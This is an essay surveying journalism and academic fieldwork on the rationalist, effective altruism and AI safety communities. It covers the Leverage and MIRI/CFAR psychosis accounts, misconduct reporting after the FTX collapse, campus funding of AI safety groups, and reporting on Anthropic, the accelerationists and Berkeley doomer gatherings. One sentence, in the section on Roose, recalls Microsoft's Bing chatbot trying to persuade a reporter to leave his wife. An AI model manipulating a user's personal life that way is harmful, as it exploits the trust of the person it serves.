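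One of Laurenson's main sources is a close friend, and she gave a toast when he married another of them. She also had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Tallinn. She discloses the friendships and the grant. The friendships probably gave her access, since Anders and others talked to her because they already trusted her. Every Leverage funder she approached declined to comment. Anders's own inquiry, which he published in 2022, attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of an unusual and emotionally intense project. Several former staff who took part told Laurenson they were bitterly disappointed with the inquiry, and two felt it "whitewashed" what had happened.

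### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

Taylor wrote *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) after a commentator claimed that established rationalist communities had norms that prevented anything like Leverage. She replied that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR in the same years.

Taylor joined MIRI in 2015, when she could have gone to Google. By early 2017 its leaders expected human-level AI much sooner than they had before, and MIRI became secretive. Researchers were not even supposed to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post about when AI would arrive because they thought a real conversation about it among rationalists might make it arrive sooner. That October, while using psychedelics to try to fix several psychological problems at once, she had a psychotic break. She believed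 that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She wrote that it was hardly surprising she came to think her own thoughts could help end the world, after more than a year of hearing that a blog post could.

Taylor knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals, and at least one of them had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She also recognised Curzi's account of debugging. A friend had said that every conversation with CFAR's head turned into a debugging session. A CFAR instructor said yes when Taylor asked whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk.

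Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misconstrued. She had described a plan of his in which a small group would use AI-designed nanotechnology to take control of the world's future. He said it was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he hadn't had much confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. He also worried that a former employer correcting such a post might discourage others from writing one. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his correction in her post, and she did the same for several other people. A magazine would have contacted Soares before publication, and readers would have seen only the final version.

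CFAR's head at first wrote that Taylor's post spoke for her. Her colleagues objected that, as far as they knew, no leader of either organisation had slept with a subordinate, and CFAR had never made staff promise not to criticise it. She agreed, and guessed that a random observer would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in its worst years. But she also volunteered that an early, peripheral member of CFAR's staff had left for a mental institution, and that debugging had plausibly contributed. She added that she had managed people by telling each of them a different story about how their work would help to save the world. These admissions are stronger evidence than most of the thread, because she had good reason to keep them to herself.

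In a comment under Taylor's post, Scott Alexander offered a different cause. He wrote that most and perhaps all of the people who became psychotic had been involved with the followers of one charismatic critic of MIRI and CFAR, or with an offshoot of that circle. He said the critic made people paranoid about both organisations and persuaded them to take a lot of drugs. He said he lacked hard evidence for some of this. Alexander softened the claim after speaking to the critic, who denied it. The two agreed that a cluster of psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network, and that the critic may not have been central to it. Another member, who suspected that his own breakdown was among those Alexander was counting, said the critic had done nothing to cause it. He added that the critic sought out people with unusual minds. If so, the critic's friends would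 have been more likely than average to break down, whatever he said to them.

Taylor noticed that some of the people who thought Leverage was crazy for believing in contagious mental objects also believed that one man could make others psychotic by talking to them. Alexander conceded that this was "very awkward".

Hardly anyone in these threads denied that several people had been seriously ill. Participants disagreed about the cause, and the proposed causes (secrecy, fear of AI, drugs, lack of sleep, earlier illness, the critic) affected many of the same people at once. In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), a follow-up two months later, Taylor also raised the possibility that professional workplaces commonly do this kind of damage and that hers was not unusual.

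### FTX brings in the investigative reporters

None of this had attracted much national coverage before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor in effective altruism and later went to prison for fraud. His foundation had given more than $160 million to the movement's causes in under nine months that year. Reporters who might once have written features about effective altruists now had a financial crime to investigate, and they wanted to know who in the movement had foreseen it.

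Within about a week, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had reported that doubts about him went back four years. The following March, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) used documents from the period and interviews with seven people to show that the warnings had reached the movement's leaders. Sources told the magazine that the leaders played down the warnings and took his money anyway.

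The misconduct investigations might have happened without the collapse of FTX, but it surely made them easier. Editors were interested, and some members had lost faith in their leaders and were more willing to talk. Reporters could also ask whether a movement that had overlooked warnings about a useful donor had also overlooked warnings about other men it found useful.

### TIME and Bloomberg Businessweek

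In the month FTX failed, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan argued on an EA forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of the access to money and opportunities. She had experienced sexual harassment, which she declined to describe publicly. One commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people. Another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning it would make members reason worse.

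Gopalakrishnan became one of the named sources for Charlotte Alter's investigation, published in TIME on 3 February 2023. Alter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people close to them. Seven women told her of misconduct that ranged from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Many of her sources asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the jobs they wanted. Gopalakrishnan said that three times in one year, men at informal gatherings had tried to recruit her into a polyamorous group and had shamed or pressured her when she refused.

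In one of the anonymous stories, a woman said that an influential figure had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she then found she was to stay in his house, and that he made a sexual remark to her there. Later that month, a trustee of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced that he was the man in the story, confirmed the core of her account, and resigned from the board. A staff member who dealt with such complaints had known about the incident since 2021. The charity hired an outside law firm to examine his conduct and how staff had handled it.

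Ellen Huet's article in Bloomberg Businessweek followed on 7 March. It focused more on the Bay Area and the rationalists than Alter's had, and it retold Taylor's breakdown for a general audience. One woman told Huet that a rationalist man had introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait". She had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, and when she asked her peers about them, they treated the behaviour as a minor flaw compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later dated an AI researcher, alleged that he committed sexual misconduct against her, and filed a report with the San Francisco police. The police report does not establish whether the allegation is true.

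At least one woman spoke to both reporters, so adding the two sets of accounts together would count her twice. Both articles have stronger evidence for managers' replies, forum comments and the dates of complaints, which are easier to check, than for what happened in bedrooms. Few people see or record such events, and reporters rarely get confirmation like the trustee's statement.

### How a complaint becomes expensive

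Alter's sources thought the movement was partly to blame, and their explanation fits much of what Curzi and Taylor had described. A woman who reports a colleague may lose her job in most workplaces, but in this community the colleague might also be her housemate's boyfriend, sit on the committee that funds her research, and know everyone at the parties where she would hear about other work. If she complained, she could lose her home, her income and most of her friends at once. The people who would hear the complaint had similar ties to the man, so they also had something to lose.

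Leverage had an extreme version of this. Its leadership controlled the buildings where many staff lived, and some foreign staff needed their jobs to keep their visas. Anders told Laurenson that when a woman there filed an official complaint of sexual misconduct against a senior member, an internal investigation concluded that he had shown bad judgement. The man denies any wrongdoing and says the complainant was an ex-girlfriend, not a co-worker, but that distinction is hard to apply in a place where people worked, lived and slept with one another.

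The mission is the other half of the explanation. If an AI safety researcher's work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, that equals 8,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. Someone used to this kind of arithmetic may decide that one woman's complaint is too small to risk the researcher's career over. The arithmetic is incomplete even on its own terms, because it leaves out the work of women who give up and go elsewhere, and the possibility that someone else could do the man's job. Taylor's account suggests that belief in the mission can also silence people without anyone invoking it. She felt guilty about writing anything even slightly critical of the community, and for many months she worried that merely doubting the party line might destroy everything.

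One commenter in the Curzi thread pointed out that newcomers often can't tell who holds an official position and who merely acts important, while established members know and assume that everyone else does too. The commenter also thought the community partly selects for people who are easy to exploit, because they are willing to work for a cause and take strange ideas seriously. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan later interviewed members of several such groups to study how they go wrong.

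All this is a convincing explanation of why someone might keep quiet, but a weaker one of why misconduct happens. Plenty of film sets, churches and university departments have had similar scandals without shared houses or a theory about human extinction.

### Seven complaints out of how many?

Members' most common objection was that nobody had shown the community to be worse than anywhere else. In the thread on Leverage, one commenter expected problems in any intense, moralistic group. The commenter thought EA and rationalist groups generally did better than many religious and political ones, though probably still not well enough. Taylor had similarly said that, despite her criticism of MIRI, her former employer, she did not regret choosing it over Google or a university.

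The objection about rates is correct. Suppose seven women tell a reporter that men in their community assaulted or harassed them over ten years. They would be 3.5 per cent of the community's women if 200 belonged to it in that time, but 0.14 per cent if 5,000 did. If a careful survey of a comparable industry found a rate of 2 per cent, the same seven interviews would make the community look worse than the industry in the first case and far better in the second. Even that comparison would be unfair, because the survey covered everyone, while the reporter heard only from women who were willing to talk to her, and the true number might be eight or eighty.

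Suppose, though, that five of the seven women had complained to the organisers at the time, and the reporter obtained the emails. In four cases the organisers never replied, or told the woman that a scandal would hurt fundraising, and left the man in charge of choosing participants for the next event. Those four complaints were badly handled whether the community had 200 women or 5,000, and an organisation can see that without knowing how it compares with others. The reporter couldn't conclude from the emails that organisers mishandle four complaints in five, because a woman whose complaint went well has less reason to call a reporter.

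In one thread, a member claimed that CFAR's leaders had known about serious harm by two men and tolerated it. A defender objected to the vagueness of "it has been alleged" and asked for specific, attributable claims. CFAR had already said publicly that it acted as soon as it learned of the first man's abuse, but that it should have noticed earlier. CFAR's head admitted that she should have been quicker about the first man and asked more questions about the second, but she disputed parts of one complainant's account. The details were in a closed Facebook group of about 130 people, so outsiders knew of the mistakes CFAR had admitted but could not judge the disputed parts.

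Members also complained that reporters merged separate groups. Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI wrote that Taylor's experience was very unlike theirs, though this did not make hers false, and that even CFAR and MIRI were distinct. The trustee who resigned had worked in England, at a charity with its own staff and board, so his case is little evidence about group houses in Berkeley. But Taylor had already explained why the merging is hard to avoid. It was clear who belonged to Leverage and who did not. CFAR invited overlapping groups of people to different events, and many of the important conversations included people who did not work there. When one of those people was harmed, no organisation was obviously responsible, which made both complaining and reporting harder.

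### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

In February 2023, the month of Alter's article, a visitor went to Berkeley to ask people what they found difficult to say. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, most of them involved in AI safety to some extent, and talked more casually with about 30. The results appeared online months later as short vignettes with mostly Shakespearean names. The subjects had read the drafts, some much more closely than others, and each vignette has a note saying whether its subject still agreed with it. The visitor chose some vignettes because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common any of these feelings were.

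Several members' accounts directly concern misconduct. "Charles" knew details of incidents as serious as sexual assault but felt uncomfortable raising them, in case he put something clumsily and people turned on him. After FTX collapsed, "Hastings" tried to warn friends about people he considered bad actors, but he found it exhausting and wasn't sure it had done any good. "Jupiter" avoided talking about the links between romance and work in EA because the subject spoiled the mood and the person he was talking to might be involved.

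In the vignette "The Seeker's Game", "Valentine" runs into an established professional who takes a liking to him and invites him to an after-hours office party, a kind of event he hadn't known existed. Several prominent researchers are there, and their ideas may help his own work. He enjoys himself, and compares the experience to a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks the next event. Nobody mistreats him, but his experience shows what a person in Gopalakrishnan's position could lose. People could exclude her by no longer inviting her, without having to fire her or turn down her grant application.

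Members showed the same caution about the AI companies. "Othello" suspected that a friend's work at a leading lab might be anything from insignificant to catastrophic, but said nothing because telling a friend that he might be destroying the world would be unbearably awkward. "Taurus" had doubts about Anthropic's deal with Google for computing power but kept them from his friends at the company, partly because he might apply for a job there and didn't want to voice concerns until he had a foot in the door. By the time the vignettes were published, he was more willing to raise such concerns with friends, though still not with acquaintances.

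## Reporters in homes, campuses and labs after ChatGPT, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. The New York Review of Books later observed that AI had recommended films, filtered spam and translated languages for years with relatively little public or political interest. Six months after the release, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The amount of coverage surprised one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he didn't think AI would cause human extinction, and that he had taken the statement to mean that the risk was worth taking seriously, without panic.

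After ChatGPT, editors wanted stories about people who feared AI, and those people had a new reason to talk. Some of them, including people around Jessica Taylor at MIRI, had long worried that publicity would make AI arrive sooner. Now there was much less to hide, and anyone who wanted governments to slow AI down needed voters to hear about the risk. Yudkowsky, who had been guarded with Tom Chivers, called for a worldwide halt in TIME in March 2023, less than two months after the magazine's misconduct investigation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that May to speak freely about the risk, as Fortune (2026) recalled. He gave the story to Cade Metz, the New York Times reporter whom many rationalists distrusted. The AI companies also became more open because they had products to sell and politicians to persuade.

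### Grants and stipends on campus

In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post published *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*. She traced the funding of student groups that were teaching people who might soon work in the industry about AI risk. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

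Tiku put the foundation's spending at nearly half a billion dollars. She reported that student leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year, and their groups up to $100,000 for expenses. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a foundation employee thanked Tiku for discussing several points with the foundation before publication and accepted the figures, but thought they needed context. The employee said that under 5 per cent of the half billion, or under $25 million over eight years, had gone to student groups and courses. The employee added that the $80,000 was for someone who took a year off to organise full time in an expensive city, and that a typical group's budget was about $7,500, most of it for food and a retreat.

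Both sets of numbers are right, because Tiku reported the maximum and the foundation reported the usual amount. Open Philanthropy's record of the *University Organizer Fellowship* lists about $6.8 million in grants from 2022 to 2024 to organisers at more than 100 universities and other places. That averages less than $70,000 per place over three years. A later version of the programme's terms offered full-time organisers in the United States a starting rate of $5,500 to $7,000 a month, so Open Philanthropy would pay some people more than $80,000 a year. Most of its grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less.

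The best evidence of what the money was for comes from one of Tiku's interviewees, Gabriel Mukobi, who founded a group called Stanford AI Alignment. *The Tree of Life*, published before the group's first academic year, describes his plan for recruiting students. Organisers would email as many students as possible, then offer free food and books at an introductory session. Reading groups would serve as a "funnel" to find the most promising and interested students, who would then enter a "pipeline" of mentoring and co-working that led to jobs in the field. Mukobi wanted the group to be separate from Stanford's EA group partly because effective altruism put off some suitable students.

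Mukobi estimated that four organisers working ten hours a week could look after 64 newcomers and 20 committed members. Their combined pay would be roughly $25,000 to $32,000 over a 30-week academic year at the $21 to $27 an hour that Open Philanthropy later quoted for undergraduates. That is very cheap for a funder who believes a few more researchers could help prevent human extinction. By June 2023 Mukobi had added a note saying the group had diverged significantly from parts of the plan, so the document is better evidence of what organisers intended than of what students experienced.

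Tiku contrasted the students with Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar of nuclear war and climate change who taught a course on human extinction with the epidemiologist Stephen Luby. Edwards took AI seriously but thought other threats were more immediate. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $1.5 million over two years for his and Luby's Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, to pay for student fellowships, research and a speaker series, and later recommended another $630,000. The foundation was therefore supporting people who disagreed about how much AI mattered, which is some evidence that it didn't fund only those who agreed with it. It also means that its funding at Stanford extended beyond one student club.

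A list of grants can show this kind of reach without anyone having to trust the reporter's impressions, but it can't show why a student came to believe that AI was dangerous. The list would be the same whether the student was persuaded by a free dinner or a good argument. Academics were also interested in that question. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023) examined the rise of AI safety at about the same time.

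Forum readers disagreed about whether Tiku had been fair. One found nothing egregious and thought the tone supportive. Another pointed out that she had called the students' concern purely hypothetical, although the autonomous weapons that worried Edwards were hypothetical too. A third asked ChatGPT, which classified the article as sceptical of effective altruism and mixed on AI safety. The foundation's employee also objected to the claim, which Tiku had reported, that AI safety distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms. The employee wrote that people don't regard concern about future sea-level rise as a distraction from today's extreme weather. The analogy works for public concern, which can grow to cover both problems, but less well for students, because each can take only one first job.

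Open Philanthropy stopped accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of 2024. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, explained that the payments had increased organisers' motivation and hours, but that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lighthaven, replied that it was a mistake to make less effective grants to look frugal. Another commenter thought that paying organisers well undercut an appeal to altruism. Rose cited surveys of organisers and didn't mention the Post, so there is no good reason to credit Tiku with the change. The following summer, the foundation handed the remaining AI safety groups to Kairos, a smaller nonprofit, as Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*.

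### Kevin Roose at Anthropic

The New York Times published Kevin Roose's *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* less than a week after Tiku's report. Roose was already famous for a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. For this article, he had spent several weeks interviewing people at Anthropic, which had about 160 employees, and sitting in on meetings as the company prepared to release a new version of Claude.

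Roose had expected the company to show him an optimistic vision of AI, but one employee told him that worry about AI often kept him awake. Another said over lunch that there was a 20 per cent chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. When Roose asked why they were building the thing they feared, their main answer was that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that less careful companies would build such models anyway.

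He also explained Constitutional AI, one of the company's methods, in which developers give a model a list of written principles and a second model checks how well the first follows them and corrects it. *NY Times Feature on Anthropic*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the article, quoted this explanation at length and judged the article positive about the company overall.

Roose's visit makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's employees were pretending to fear AI. Many people described similar fears in long conversations, and members of the community had expressed them well before there was anything to sell. But even sincere fear can be good for business, especially at a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors. Some critics of the industry regard talk of doom as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Anthropic had little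 to lose by letting a reporter hear that its staff took danger seriously, whereas it would have been much riskier to let him hear an argument about whether to delay a release for safety reasons, or read the emails that followed.

People outside the office could also have told him things that employees were unlikely to. A reporter visiting the office would not meet people like "Taurus", from the Berkeley vignettes, who kept his doubts about the company from friends who worked there.

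Roose ended by saying he found the company's anxiety strangely reassuring and wished the founders of social media companies had worried as much. The comparison of attitudes is reasonable, but it's weak evidence about safety, since engineers can worry about a product and still release it on schedule. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who had written about Scott Alexander's blog, later got much longer access. He spent months inside Anthropic, according to Texas Public Radio (2026), though he too needed the company's permission.

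### The accelerationists

By late 2023 reporters were also covering the doomers' opponents, a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. It began online in 2022, and its name parodies effective altruism. Its founders argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy. They counted life, intelligence and markets among these, and concluded that people should help the process along. Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a natural process can still be bad for us. Most supporters seem to have been drawn by a simpler argument, that AI will cure diseases and make people rich, so delaying it means more people die. The investor Marc Andreessen took this furthest in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, where he called it a form of murder to hold back AI that could have prevented deaths.

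The movement's best-known advocate was an anonymous Twitter account named Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that it belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The magazine had asked a forensic expert to compare recordings of Jezos and Verdon, and Verdon then confirmed that the account was his. Forbes said that his growing influence made his name a matter of public interest. The Times's plan to name Alexander had led to the same dispute, but Forbes had a stronger case, because naming Verdon revealed that he ran a start-up designing AI hardware and stood to profit from the policies he promoted. He later appeared on *The Accelerationists*, an episode of a Longview podcast about the movement.

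Roose also wrote about the accelerationists, in *This A.I. Subculture's Motto: Go, Go, Go* (2023). He described a San Francisco party where the musician Grimes played records and a banner read "Accelerate or die". The scene shows how the movement liked to present itself, but it is weak evidence of how many people there had a considered view on AI policy, since some had surely come to hear Grimes.

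With two named sides, reporters could tell clear stories, and they soon had one at OpenAI. The company's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, so many people saw the dismissal as a failed coup by doomers. The board said it had dismissed Altman because he was not consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Beliefs about AI risk may have made the directors less tolerant of not being informed, but a board with no view on human extinction could have had the same complaint.

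The division into doomers and accelerationists, the camps that fought on Twitter, also left out many people, such as those worried about algorithms that wrongly deny benefits. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on Schneier's blog, sorted those arguing about AI partly by whether they talked about safety, ethics, security or economics.

### Dinner at Katja Grace's

Andrew Marantz met both sides for The New Yorker. *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024) begins in West Berkeley at the home of Katja Grace, the lead researcher at a nonprofit called AI Impacts, who had once worked for Yudkowsky. Her dinners brought together people in AI safety and others who were curious about it.

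One afternoon in November 2023, Marantz watched her prepare a meal for six. She had broken the cooking into tiny steps on a whiteboard. He noticed air purifiers, a pantry stocked with nonperishable food, and a machine for laboratory-quality virus tests. The guests included Paul Crowley, a cryptographer at Google; Michael Nielsen, an expert on quantum computing; Josh Rosenberg, who ran the Forecasting Research Institute; and a former OpenAI researcher. Most declined the wine and beer. They talked until midnight, and Marantz found them courteous, argumentative and unusually willing to reconsider basic assumptions.

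Crowley argued that people are building machines that might become vastly more intelligent than we are, and that this seems dangerous. Rosenberg asked whether intelligence itself was the dangerous part. Grace pointed out that mice do fine in a world with elephants, and Nielsen that rabbits are cleverer than the myxoma virus that kills them. Nobody at the table treated the danger as settled doctrine, which counts against the common comparison with a cult, although people may also be on their best behaviour in front of a reporter.

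Marantz reported that people at such gatherings often start conversations by asking for someone's p(doom). Here, Crowley's figure was well above 80 per cent. The others didn't want to commit themselves and deferred to Grace, who would say only that hers was between 10 and 90 per cent, and that even 10 per cent would be unacceptably high. She and Crowley could therefore agree on what to do despite their different estimates. An accelerationist who also said 10 per cent might disagree with both of them because he thought the benefits were worth the risk.

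The numbers are also hard to compare because Marantz defined p(doom) as the chance that AI kills everyone *if* it becomes smarter than people, while others use the term for the overall chance. Suppose a guest thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will surpass people this century, and a 40 per cent chance that it will kill everyone if it does. Her p(doom) is 40 per cent by Marantz's definition and 20 per cent overall (0.5 × 0.4), provided that only smarter-than-human AI could kill everyone. Two guests with the same beliefs could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of two. A blogger's summary of the article, *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), mistakenly describes people as answering the question by naming the moment when AI matches human abilities.

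Grace had separately studied what AI researchers in general believe, which a dinner for six could not show. In January 2024, she and her colleagues reported the results of a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. The guests' concern was therefore less eccentric than the setting made it look, though Crowley's estimate was far above the median.

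Marantz's article also covered the accelerationists, who told him that the fear of extinction was a kind of mass hysteria and that AI would bring interstellar travel and an end to disease if the worriers got out of the way. He thought the two camps looked from a distance like branches of one tribe, because both believed that nothing mattered as much as AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, went further and told him that the same people alternated between selling utopia and selling doom. Marantz's version is easier to defend, because people on the two sides shared a vocabulary and lived in the same few neighbourhoods but wanted opposite laws.

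He estimated that a few hundred people were working full time to prevent an AI catastrophe, some of them as advisers to governments and companies. He concluded that work, friendship and romance overlapped in this very small world, and that the overlap mattered because so much money was involved. His strongest example was Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. At the time, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky also lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation.

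Anyone could check this, because Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationships when it published the grant. An employee of another organisation that it funded told Marantz that people there had laughed when asked about their conflict-of-interest policy. Readers can't check that remark, and the disclosure suggests that the foundation took conflicts more seriously than the anecdote implies, although disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. Marantz's evening in Berkeley helps explain how such ties form, but the evidence that they reached OpenAI's board comes from the public record.

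### Clothes, furniture and arguments

Members mostly liked the article. Covarrubias (2024), who linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "honest, balanced, and even funny", and thought it presented AI safety in a good light without taking a position. Crowley was less satisfied. According to Covarrubias, he was mostly concerned that the article focused on the people Marantz had interviewed rather than on their ideas. Crowley may have felt this personally, because Marantz had described his black T-shirt, black jeans and dyed black hair.

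His objection applies to much of the writing about this community. A reader who learns that someone stockpiles food and owns a virus-testing machine may decide she is anxious and discount what she says about AI. But anxious people are sometimes right, and the machine has no bearing on whether engineers can control a system more intelligent than they are. Personal details can also make the danger feel real, as Roose's description of sleepless engineers does, though their insomnia is no better evidence about AI than her stockpile is.

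Marantz included Crowley's argument and the guests' replies, but only in a few lines that worked mainly as conversation. Grace had treated the same problem at length in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* recommended to listeners. In that essay she looked for gaps in her own side's case. Advanced AI systems might not pursue goals single-mindedly. Their values might differ from ours only slightly, and a slight difference might not be disastrous. Intelligence might also give them less power than people assume, which was roughly the point of the elephants and the mice. Readers could use that list to find where they disagree with Crowley, which is hard to do from a description of how he and his friends live.

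Still, most magazine readers can't judge a technical argument about machines that don't exist yet. They have to decide whom to trust, so it helps to know who pays a researcher, whether she changes her mind when someone makes a good point, and whether her friends would tell her if she were wrong. *AI Risks* similarly advised readers to look for the motives behind each camp's language. Readers can't tell from motives whether a claim is true, but they can use them to decide how carefully to check it. By this standard, Marantz's account of Grace's uncertainty and Open Philanthropy's conflicts belongs in the article, while the description of Crowley's hair only adds colour.

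Reporters can also explain the argument for AI risk. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommended a podcast in which the journalist Ben Bradford presented her case that AI threatens humanity's survival. She was thrilled with it, and admitted that she had kept putting off writing a short version of the case herself.

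## Academic fieldwork and interviews, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Holly Elmore, who later campaigned for a pause in AI development, wrote that her fellow effective altruists should commission an ethnography of their movement, perhaps regularly, or interest a doctoral student in writing one. Several academics have since studied the movement and the AI safety researchers it helped to fund. Most of their published work draws on interviews and documents, and the longest fieldwork in the Bay Area is still unpublished.

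### Elmore's proposal

Elmore thought that many of the biggest disagreements in effective altruism had little to do with facts. People differed in how real a catastrophe felt to them or how they weighed suffering against happiness, and debate seldom changed their minds. The movement was also turning towards the distant future, where few predictions can be tested soon enough to expose anyone's bias. She didn't know how to judge between her own biases and other people's, so she wanted an outsider to set aside whether members' beliefs were true and describe what those beliefs did for them. Above all, she wanted to know which beliefs members had the strongest reasons to keep even if they were false.

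Someone in Berkeley who believes that AI may soon kill everyone may owe their job and most of their friendships to that belief. The belief could still be true, but its holders would have reasons to keep it if the evidence turned against it, so it is a good candidate for extra checking by some method other than ethnography. A fieldworker could also look for direct signs of social influence. If people who move away for unrelated jobs stop worrying about AI within a year, without meeting any new argument, being around other worried people probably helped convince them. Such evidence would need careful interpretation, because people who already have doubts are more likely to leave.

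One member replied that effective altruists should simply write more about why they donate as they do. Another expected such accounts to mislead, since people publish the reasons that are easy to defend and leave out the unflattering ones. Elmore said she was looking for influences that members were too deep inside the movement to notice.

### The London dissertation

*Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots* (Milan_Griffes, 2019) introduced the Effective Altruism Forum to Dan Artus's dissertation of the same name, a study of the movement's London branch. London is a useful comparison with the Bay Area because the members Artus described were mostly deciding how to give money away, and nobody there seemed to be building the technology they feared.

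Artus found that effective altruists first worked out where their help would do the most good and then felt empathy for the people concerned, although critics often say they have replaced empathy with arithmetic. One woman tried to keep emotion out of her ethical decisions, while other members watched videos of factory farms when they needed motivation. Someone described giving to an ineffective local charity as a guilty pleasure, like buying an ice cream.

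The part closest to Elmore's request concerns a volunteer, "Sarah". By Artus's account, she had no decisive objection to any one thing members did, but she disliked the person she would become if she joined in. She thanked them for their time and left. A commenter on the forum recognised this, writing that some people accept the logic but can't see themselves as the high-earning hero of a story about extreme inequality. If that is right, other people presumably stay partly because they like seeing themselves as that hero, a motive that would never come up in a debate about the merits of bed nets.

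Elmore had hoped that an ethnography would improve members' thinking, but they gave the dissertation a mixed reception. One got little out of the first chapter and posted two passages they couldn't understand. Another found the later chapters clearer. Readers teased Artus for describing a visiting Oxford researcher as part Thor, part Californian surfer, and one complained that he mentioned the movement's "profound limitations" without saying what they were.

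### Ahmed and colleagues on how a field grows

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed came across effective altruists and their friends at AI events, where they formed a close group on the edge of the mainstream. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried began spending heavily on their causes. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to know what such a tight-knit group would do with so much money. She and four colleagues at Princeton started with the projects that his FTX Future Fund supported and expanded their research from there. They published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal First Monday in 2024.

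An epistemic culture is the set of practices a community shares for producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in the 1990s by comparing particle physicists, who work in enormous teams, with molecular biologists, who work at their own benches. The two groups have different habits for deciding when to believe a result. Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four places to learn how people in AI safety come to believe claims about machines that nobody has built yet, and how they pass those beliefs on.

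They began with web forums and career advice. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, directs readers to important, tractable and neglected problems and lists jobs that address them, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. On the forums, people post research without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the matter is urgent.

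AI forecasting came next. A forecaster who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gives other people a reason to change careers now. Ahmed told Overthink that she was curious what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time had passed. That is a fair test, though it should also apply to people who expected progress to stall.

The remaining two were research papers and prize competitions. Papers turn a general worry into technical problems that a newcomer can start working on, such as how to align an AI system with human values. Prizes pay people to work on problems the sponsors have chosen, and can attract entrants who had never thought about AI risk.

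Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another and together sustain a single "AI safety epistemic community". They illustrate this with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads forum papers on safety in the evenings. The student then realises that the community behind these choices also influences companies, universities, journalists and governments. Gabriel Mukobi's plan for Stanford, with its funnel and pipeline, shows that real organisers were trying to create almost exactly this path.

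The analysis explains well how the community recruits and keeps people. It doesn't show whether its members are mistaken, because cancer research also has careers advice, forecasts, papers and prizes. Because the analysis starts from one funder's grants, it may also treat people as a community when they don't think of themselves as one. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the fund's recipients were computer science professors who used the money to get out of teaching for a term and regarded it as just another grant.

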